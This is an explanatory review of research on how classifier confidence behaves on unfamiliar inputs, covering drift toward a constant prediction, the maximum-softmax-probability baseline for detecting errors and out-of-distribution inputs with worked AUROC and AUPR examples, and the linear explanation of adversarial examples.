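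As the OOD score rose, average predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The trend was fairly consistent across types of data and three loss functions. One of the loss functions trains the network to predict a spread as well as a value, and on CIFAR-10 and MNIST the predicted spread grew as the inputs became less familiar. That growth counts against the simpler explanation that all of a network's outputs shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

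The evidence has limits, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A high OOD score shows only that two datasets are easy to tell apart. A test set of only white cats would score highly against a varied set of cats, although the network might classify every white cat correctly. The distance to the constant is an average over a test set, so it can fall while the network still gives confident wrong answers on some inputs. The study also concerned covariate shift, where a correct label exists, so it did not test inputs from new classes, such as the bicycle.

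The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only misclassified reviews, but networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes even when the data are familiar, so this selection alone could produce some of the drift. This matters because, of the networks tested on the eight datasets, only the one for Amazon reviews was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

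When this drift occurs, engineers can use it to make a network abstain more often on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain more often. This happened on all four datasets they tried. Standard classifiers almost never abstained on the same data, because their training never favoured it.

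### How the signal fades

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a weaker signal inside the network. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights. After training, the weights respond strongly to a small set of directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along these. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the product is smaller than for training inputs. This shrinkage accumulates over successive layers, and by the final layers the biases, which are the same for every input, mostly determine the output.

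The researchers checked the last step by replacing the signal with zero at a late layer. The output closely matched the optimal constant solution, which suggests that the biases encode that solution.

Suppose the animal classifier's final biases are 0 for cat, −0.51 for dog and −0.92 for horse. With no other signal, softmax turns these into the training mix of 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses. Suppose also that a cat-like signal of strength s adds 4s to the cat logit.

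| Signal strength s | Confidence in cat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 99.97% |

If a typical cat photograph has a strength of 1, an unfamiliar image with only faint traces of a cat might have a strength of 0.25. The network's confidence that the image shows a cat then falls from 98% to 73%, about halfway to the default of 50%.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a similar explanation of why many detectors of new classes work. On this account, an unfamiliar object produces weaker activity because it lacks the features the network has learned, and the detectors respond to that absence rather than to anything new in the image.

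Kang and colleagues also derived the effect mathematically for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network. They proved that the network produces a large output only if the features in each layer lie close to a single direction. They did not prove that the features of unfamiliar inputs do not lie close to that direction, but they consider it likely because training never adjusts the network to such inputs, and their measurements support it.

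### Exceptions to the drift

Adversarial examples are one exception. Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, but the classifier's outputs on them were further from the optimal constant solution. Their features were also larger than those of ordinary digits at every layer the researchers measured. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns features with the network's weights, which is the reverse of what happens when the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink.

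This is a real difference between adversarial examples and most of the shifts in the study, but it comes from one attack on one small network. The other exception involved no attack. The researchers trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, as expected, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away from it and made the features larger. The network also estimated higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, and so estimated very high ages for noisy skin.

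Ordinary corruption can strengthen a signal, as an attack can, if it happens to resemble something the network uses, so large features don't prove that an input was attacked.

### Two ways of being far away

The theorem and the drift can both hold in the same network. Multiplying a cat photograph by 10 strengthens every feature in it, which moves it down the table of signal strengths. Replacing the cat with an unfamiliar object removes many of those features, which moves the input up the table. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed, which have no biases except sometimes in the last layer, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the signal by exactly 10. They considered only inputs up to a fixed length, so runaway confidence does not arise in their analysis.

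Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already separated these two meanings of "far". They argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations are misleading. With two input dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a training point outwards, which magnifies it. A network trained on such simple inputs also has little to extract from them, so it never learns to filter out irrelevant ones. A deep image classifier does learn this, and most strange images contain few of the features it has learned to detect.

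To test the idea, they trained a network on 9 × 9 pixel black-and-white digits and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits. High confidence on a random pattern therefore depended on features from training, but traces of them were enough.

Pearce and colleagues describe confidence in terms of the overall strength of the final features and how closely their pattern matches one of the training classes. Halving the strength has the same effect on softmax as doubling the temperature. An unfamiliar image can lower confidence by producing weak features or a mixture of features that no training class has.

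A third possibility is that an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final features as a training image, so the network treats the two alike, without runaway extrapolation or drift. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap matters. They trained networks on each of five sets of small images and used the other four sets as unfamiliar inputs. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

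On average, overlap accounted for 7.4 points of the shortfall from a perfect score of 100%, while softmax extrapolation and uncertainty about ambiguous training images together accounted for 4.2. On the two simplest datasets, extrapolation and ambiguity accounted for more of the shortfall than overlap did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. The overlap figures may be too high, because the researchers attributed to overlap every failure that their best alternative detector could not remove.

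Rocha and colleagues also conclude that the theorem and the drift are each correct in their own setting, but they separate the settings differently. They limit their claim about divergence to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, since softmax probabilities cannot exceed 100%. That leaves out the case Hein and colleagues proved, in which the probabilities stay bounded but the logits behind them do not. They do make the useful practical point that a network that has drifted back to its default may be harder to catch, because a plausible middling answer attracts less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

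### Normalisation and transformers

Unlike the networks in the theorem, transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network, and many use a smooth unit called GELU instead of ReLU.

Changing the unit makes little difference far from the training data. A single GELU unit levels off in one direction and grows in the other, but a network of them can grow in both. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 units on x², and it grew in both directions because 34 of its units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the correct answer was 40,000. Of 15 such networks of various sizes, 14 grew in both directions. The other ended training with only positive input weights and levelled off on the left, as the one-unit classifier does.

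Layer normalisation matters far more. It subtracts the average from a list of features and divides the result by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). As a result, making an input ten times larger has little or no effect on later layers.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that when an infinitely wide network with at least one layer normalisation is trained to convergence on squared error, its expected output stays within a finite bound for every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof depends on how training behaves in such networks, because other weights could fit the data equally well and still produce unbounded outputs.

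They also tested ordinary small networks, training them on proteins with a surface area below a cutoff. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation, while those without it explained 31%. On proteins like those in the training data, the two kinds were almost equal, at about 60% and 58%.

A classifier with bounded outputs can still be very confident. In a two-class problem, if the logits can differ by at most 10, confidence can still reach 99.995%. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation, and they note that continuing a straight line is sometimes right.

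Normalisation also complicates the explanation for the drift, because it can stop the final features from shrinking. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that the final features of a small vision transformer trained on MNIST had an average length of 12.67, which varied by about 1% between training runs. Before the last normalisation, the length was about 907 and varied by 15.5%. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small image networks with layer normalisation. This is possible because normalisation fixes the length of the features but not their direction, and features that point away from the next layer's weights still produce a weak signal.

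In larger models, unfamiliar images don't always produce shorter features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared feature lengths across a range of ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. Photographs of objects from outside the ImageNet classes often had longer features than ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise usually had shorter ones. They suggest that earlier reports of shrinking features relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. The kind of shift may also matter, since Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in an ImageNet network when they tested it on sketches and other renditions of familiar classes. Longer features don't necessarily mean higher confidence, because an unusual mixture can still lower it, but they do rule out shrinking length as a general explanation.

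Experiments on transformers that work with tables give some indirect evidence that these models are less confident on shifted data. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that read a set of labelled rows and then classify new rows without further training. They briefly retrained the last part of each model to contradict its original answers on a new batch of rows while staying correct on familiar ones. These two goals should conflict most when the model gave its original answers high probability. In nine of ten datasets, the conflict was weaker for shifted rows than for familiar ones. This is consistent with the models being less confident about shifted data, but the experiment did not measure how far their predictions had moved towards a constant.

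## The 2017 baseline: detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs from softmax probabilities

A classifier's confidence is often far too high on unfamiliar inputs, but it is usually somewhat lower than on familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether this difference is large enough to be useful. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2017, and its method became the standard that researchers try to beat with later detectors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still describes it as the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

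### The method

The paper addresses error detection, which means predicting whether the classifier will get a test example wrong, and OOD detection, which means predicting whether an example came from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier can make errors on familiar inputs and classify unfamiliar ones correctly. For example, a digit classifier may misread an untidy 7 from its own test set, while a classifier trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones may correctly judge a review of a toaster.

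Hendrycks and Gimpel use the same score for both problems: the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on the input as usual.
2. Take the largest softmax probability.
3. Accept the answer if this probability reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, reject it or pass the input to a person.

If the animal classifier produces logits of 2, 1 and 0, the MSP is 67%, so a threshold of 60% accepts the answer and one of 80% rejects it. The method needs no retraining, no examples of unfamiliar inputs and almost no extra computation.

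*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already found that rejecting answers with a low softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects. It did not solve the problem of fooling images, which are optimised to get a confident label although people see no such object in them. Hendrycks and Gimpel added evidence from images, text and speech, and a test that others could easily repeat. They trained a classifier on one public dataset and took unfamiliar inputs from another. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

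### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids both problems. It is the chance that a random familiar input scores above a random unfamiliar one or, in error detection, that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at every threshold.

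Suppose a classifier has these confidence scores on ten inputs:

| Inputs | Confidence scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | .99, .97, .95, .90, .70 | .90 |
| Unfamiliar | .96, .85, .80, .75, .60 | .79 |

Pairing each of the five familiar inputs with each of the five unfamiliar ones gives 25 pairs. The familiar inputs at .99 and .97 score higher than all five unfamiliar inputs, those at .95 and .90 score higher than four each, and the one at .70 scores higher than only one. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 76%. The mean confidence of 79% on unfamiliar inputs does not affect this result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

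Using the detector still requires choosing a threshold. A threshold of .90 accepts four of the five familiar inputs and one of the five unfamiliar ones. Accepting all the familiar inputs requires a threshold of .70, which also accepts four of the five unfamiliar ones. Later papers therefore often report the false positive rate at 95%, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports a rate of 34.7% for the MSP baseline in one case.

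Hendrycks and Gimpel also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on which group counts as positive. If the detector is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, those are the positives. Precision is then the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. AUPR is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves to catch more of the unfamiliar inputs.

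In the example, the detector flags the least confident inputs first. The first flag, at .60, is correct, so precision is 1/1. To reach the next unfamiliar input, at .75, the detector must also flag the familiar one at .70, so precision falls to 2/3. Precision rises to 3/4 and then 4/5 at the next two unfamiliar inputs, and falls to 5/8 at the last one, at .96. These five figures average 77%.

Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common each group is. Suppose there are ten times as many familiar inputs, with the same mix of scores. AUROC is still 76%, but AUPR falls to 37%. At a threshold of .90, the detector originally flagged five inputs, four of them unfamiliar. It now flags 14, and still only four are unfamiliar, so most of its alarms are false. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random detector's AUPR equals the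 share of positives. Here that share falls from 50% to 9%, so 37% is still much better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel report this base rate beside every AUPR and calculate AUPR twice, with each group in turn as the positives.

They included AUPR because they thought AUROC was less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that AUPR is generally better for such imbalanced groups. They prove that AUROC counts all ranking mistakes equally, whereas AUPR gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. In the balanced example, with familiar inputs as the positives, there is one mistake near the top (.96 above .95) and another near the bottom (.75 above .70). Correcting either one raises AUROC by 4 points, but AUPR rises by 5 points when the top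 one is corrected and by only 1.4 when the bottom one is. The better measure is therefore the one whose weighting matches how serious the mistakes are, whatever the sizes of the groups.

### Detecting errors

The classifiers in the error detection tests were small, even for 2016. The largest image model was a 40-layer residual network. The film review classifier was a linear model that represented each word as a learned list of numbers and averaged these lists across the review. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The newsgroup and Reuters classifiers sorted documents by topic, and the taggers labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

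| Classifier's task | Test error | Mean confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 53% | 89% |
| Reuters news, 40 topics | 7.6% | 62% | 91% |
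| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 71% | 96% |
| Parts of speech, Twitter | 12.6% | 69% | 89% |

In every task, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones far more often than chance. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, which would reassure most users, but a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time.

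AUPR depends heavily on the base rate of errors. With errors as the positives, AUPR was 48% for MNIST and 62% for CIFAR-100. This reverses their order by AUROC because errors made up only 1.7% of the MNIST test set but 21% of the CIFAR-100 test set. The MNIST detector was much better than chance, but an AUPR of 48% still implies many false alarms for anyone who wants to catch most of the errors.

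### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel compared each classifier's confidence on its own test set with its confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Some of these inputs were images of random noise, and others were real images, documents or recordings. For the topic classifiers, the researchers left some topics out of training and used documents on those topics as the unfamiliar inputs.

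| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
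| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| Reuters, 40 topics | 12 other topics | 47% | 95% |
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| Clear English speech | The same speech with background noise | 52–60% | 98–100% |
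| Clear English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise (random pixel values drawn from a bell curve), which contains no digit. The AUROC was still 90%, because the classifier was even more confident about most real digits. Confidence was therefore useful for ranking inputs, but misleading as a probability of being right.

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers both had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. A score of 77% was presumably more unusual for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which had far fewer classes to confuse. So a threshold that works for one network may be useless for another.

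Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high figures to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Engineers can lower the figures without changing the AUROC by applying any formula that keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling always keeps that order with two classes but can change it with more, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) describes it as preserving the ranking. If the animal classifier gives one photograph logits of (4, 3, 0) and another (1.5, 0, 0), its confidence is 72% on the first and 69% on the second. Halving the temperature doubles the logits and changes the figures to 88% and 91%, which reverses the order.

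### Where the baseline was weak

The lowest AUROC was 61%, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate scores between 60% and 70% as poor, on a rough scale they call debatable. The tagger's average confidence on weblogs was 93%, so almost any confidence threshold that accepted newspaper text would also have accepted most weblogs. They note that the weblogs were unusually similar to the training data. Tweets differ more in style from newspaper text, and the AUROC for them was 80%.

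Similarity may also explain the other weak results. The held-out newsgroups (75%) came from the same collection as the training topics, and discussions of related subjects share much of their vocabulary. The printed characters (85%) are made of strokes, like digits, and a capital I can look just like a 1. But topics from the same collection weren't always hard to detect, since the AUROC for held-out Reuters topics was at least 92%.

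The baseline worked well on the speech recogniser only after an adjustment. At most moments the recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence, whether or not the audio is unusual, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank out and computed the softmax probabilities over actual speech sounds only. Taking the top probability is therefore not always enough for models that produce sequences.

Some of the tests also measure something other than failure. A topic classifier is bound to mislabel a post on a new topic, because none of its labels is correct. A film review classifier can still be right about a product review, since that is also favourable or unfavourable, but Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how accurate theirs was on product reviews. A detector that rejects these reviews gets a high AUROC even if the classifier would have judged most of them correctly. *A Call to Reflect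 on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of OOD research in general, and argues that if a detector is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes, researchers should test whether it does.

A smaller uncertainty is which familiar inputs the tests included. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe them in one place as the correctly classified test examples and in another as all the test examples. They list familiar images as 49% of the total in the CIFAR-10 noise test and 43% in the CIFAR-100 one. If both tests used as many noise images as there were test images, these figures suggest that Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the misclassified images, of which CIFAR-100 had many more. That would make detection look easier, because misclassified images tend to have low confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving them out when the unfamiliar inputs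 belong to new classes, because otherwise the test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Why the ranking works

Softmax probabilities can help detect errors on familiar data because cross-entropy training encourages higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be right. The expected loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. *Knowing When to Answer* proves that if the confidence in each answer equals the true probability that it is right, accepting the most confident answers first gives the fewest expected errors, however many answers the system accepts. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over groups of predictions. The ranking can still be good without it, as long as answers with higher confidence are more likely to be right.

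This argument does not cover inputs from new classes, for which every answer is wrong. Pearce and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the last layer. Ignoring the biases, which they found to be small, each logit is

zᵢ = ‖h‖ · ‖wᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

where h is the list of final features, wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, and θᵢ is the angle between them. The length ‖h‖ measures how strong the features are, and the angle measures how closely their pattern matches the class.

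Under simplifying assumptions, including classes of equal size, Pearce and colleagues proved that the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors are equally long and point as far apart as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two of them is then −1/(K − 1) for K classes, which gives 120° for three classes. The features of each class form a tight cluster along that class's weight vector. The trained networks they measured came reasonably close to this arrangement, although related classes such as dog breeds stayed closer together.

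Suppose the animal classifier has this ideal arrangement, with weight vectors of length 1, and a typical cat photograph produces a feature vector of length 4 that points in the same direction as the cat weight vector. An unfamiliar image might produce a shorter feature vector, or one that points partly towards another class.

| Image | Feature length | Angle from cat, towards dog | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Confidence |
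|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 4 | 0° | 4, −2, −2 | 99.5% |
| Mixed features | 4 | 30° | 3.46, 0, −3.46 | 97% |
| Weak features | 2 | 0° | 2, −1, −1 | 91% |
| Weak and mixed features | 2 | 30° | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 83% |

The classifier is at least 83% confident about every image, but a 99% threshold would accept the typical cat and reject the other three. Confidence values can therefore be badly wrong and still rank the images in a useful order.

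An experiment by Pearce and colleagues supports the claim that the arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors matters. They trained a small image network on three of the MNIST digits, either fixing these vectors in one of several arrangements or letting training adjust them. Every version was about 99.5% accurate on digits, but MSP separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the vectors were evenly spread or trainable.

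However, more even spacing and tighter clusters are not always better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier research in which networks that shrank each class's features almost to a point were worse at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

There is also direct evidence that many unfamiliar images produce weak features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activity exceeded a fixed level. Images from the six known classes averaged about ten such features, and those from the other four averaged about six. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's features for images of house numbers tended to be close to zero. But Müller and Hein found that larger ImageNet classifiers often produce longer features for unfamiliar photographs, so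 in those models a successful ranking must depend more on their direction.

This explanation also predicts some failures. If a low score means that familiar features are missing, hiding a familiar object should cause a false alarm. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the main object in photographs of known classes, using the largest logit as the score instead of MSP. The AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. They also predict that the detector would miss an unknown object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object would keep the score high.

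### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not expect MSP to be the best possible detector. To show that a network contains other useful information, they built a second detector, which they called the abnormality module, in three stages:

1. They trained the classifier together with a decoder, a set of layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. Both used only familiar data.
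2. They froze these layers, subtracted each reconstruction from the original input, and squared the differences. A decoder that has learned to reconstruct digits should make larger errors on other images.
3. They trained some further layers to distinguish clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. The output is a score for how normal an input is.

They tested the module on a different speech network from the one in the earlier tests. This network identified the speech sound at the centre of a short stretch of audio. The distorted training examples contained three kinds of synthetic noise, but the test recordings contained real noise from places such as airports and restaurants, which the module had not trained on.

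| Unfamiliar audio | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant noise | 68% | 95% |
| Car noise | 70% | 98% |
| Airport noise | 75% | 100% |
| Background voices | 94% | 100% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average of all nine tests | 80% | 97% |

The module also raised the average AUROC for MNIST from 93% to 100%. One of the five tests in that average was easier than it looks, because some of the distorted training images had added Gaussian noise and the test images were pure Gaussian noise.

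In the speech test, the module clearly improved the detection of unusual audio, but this is weaker evidence that it detects failures. The noise raised this network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so there was little reason to expect its confidence to fall. In the earlier tests, similar noise more than doubled the other recogniser's errors, and MSP detected it almost perfectly. This suggests that MSP responded to how much the noise disrupted the network's predictions. The module could detect the noise even when it had little effect on accuracy.

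Which of these is more useful depends on the purpose. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that it may be important to know that an input is unfamiliar even when the network's prediction is correct. A hospital might want to know that a new scanner is in use before any errors appear. But a system that rejects every noisy recording would discard many correct answers. The module also lacks the baseline's main practical advantage, because it needs extra layers, extra training and distorted examples.

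### What the paper left open

Most of the test sets were easy, because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs came from separate collections that differed in many ways. Dietterich and Guyer set a harder test by dividing the classes of a single collection into known and new ones. The AUROC of MSP was 88% on CIFAR-10 (six known classes and four new) and 73% on CIFAR-100 (ten known and ten new). On the harder of two ImageNet tests (1,000 known and 1,000 new), it was 72%. These networks were larger than most of those in the 2017 paper, so weak classifiers are unlikely to explain the lower scores.

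It was also unclear whether the results would hold for larger models, but for error detection they mostly have. Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with newer scores on vision transformers and on convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s. They tested familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No newer method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range, though some did better on new classes, especially ones that looked very different from the training images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no method that consistently beat softmax confidence at catching errors. Methods that had improved OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily help with errors on familiar images.

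In larger models, confidence is often so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 100%, so the rounded answers tie and can't be ranked by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened in 82% of cases for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 86% to 95%. Studies that overlook this rounding underestimate the baseline.

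Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that an answer is more reliable if it stays the same when the image is slightly altered. They altered each image in six ways, including rotating, blurring and brightening it, and recorded whether the label and the confidence changed. Over 201 evaluations, this method was worse on average than MSP at detecting errors on unaltered test sets in every family of models. For pretrained convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

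The extra checks add little because the original output already shows how close the classifier was to choosing a different label. A change to the image can alter the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two, and the original output includes the size of that gap. Among images with similar gaps, how far the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The checks did help where confidence was misleading, such as on photographs with added noise, but that advantage did not carry over to types of shift absent from the data used to develop the detector.

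None of these results guarantees anything about a single input. In the ten-input example, one unfamiliar input had a confidence of .96, higher than three of the five familiar ones, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject those three. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a way to set the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the error rate stays below a chosen limit. But a limit of 2% still allows one in 50 accepted answers to be wrong, and the method doesn't identify which. The method also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold, which is not true of OOD inputs.

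An attacker can exploit this by searching for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Kalita and Singh altered images to cause errors, changing pixel values by at most 2/255 of their range, and MSP distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 37%. This is worse than guessing because the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. A threshold would therefore tend to reject the clean images first. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial images out of the baseline paper and studied how to detect them in a separate one.

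## The early case for separating unfamiliar inputs from adversarial examples

Between 2014 and 2018, several influential papers treated unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples as separate problems, usually without much argument. The best support for separating them is simple arithmetic about inputs with many values, but the researchers who published it concluded that the two problems have the same cause.

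### The linear account

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. On that view, errors lie in tiny pockets scattered among correctly classified images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. Suppose no single value may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. The total rise is

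w·η = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. The more values an image has, the larger the total effect can be, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.007, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

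Suppose the animal classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and the change raises the logit for dog. Random signs reduce the confidence in cat from 66.5% to 66.0%. Matched signs make the classifier more than 99.9% confident that the photograph shows a dog.

Fewer than one in a billion trillion random choices of signs would raise the score by even 0.27. But an attacker with access to the classifier can get the matching sign for every value from the gradient. Adversarial examples are therefore poor evidence of how a classifier behaves on average, and a classifier that behaves well on average may still have them.

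Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose ReLUs and similar units precisely because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They tested their account with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the loss J in place of the weights:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

With ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, set to 0.007, the attack changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, from panda to gibbon. On the network's own scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With ε at 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits readable, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack assumes the network is roughly linear, and it would not work so reliably if errors lay only in tiny pockets of the input space.

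### How far the arithmetic holds

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. If the nearest boundary is flat enough and lies at distance r from an image, noise in a random direction must have a length of about √n × r to cross it, where n is the number of input values. For the ImageNet classifiers they tested, √n is about 400. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for two common types of noise.

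Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only m randomly chosen dimensions out of n. This attacker needs a change of size about √(n/m) × r, where r is the size of the smallest change that works when all n dimensions are available. They tested four pairings of network and dataset, with m ranging from 1% to 100% of the dimensions, and the average sizes were within 10% of the formula. With 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be only ten times as large as r. A change can therefore be mostly random and still exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

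The calculation for random signs also doesn't describe every natural shift. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels in a coordinated way, so their effects on the score may not cancel out. Although the calculation explains why a classifier can withstand faint random noise and still be vulnerable to an attack, it doesn't show that the classifier will cope with a natural shift such as a new camera.

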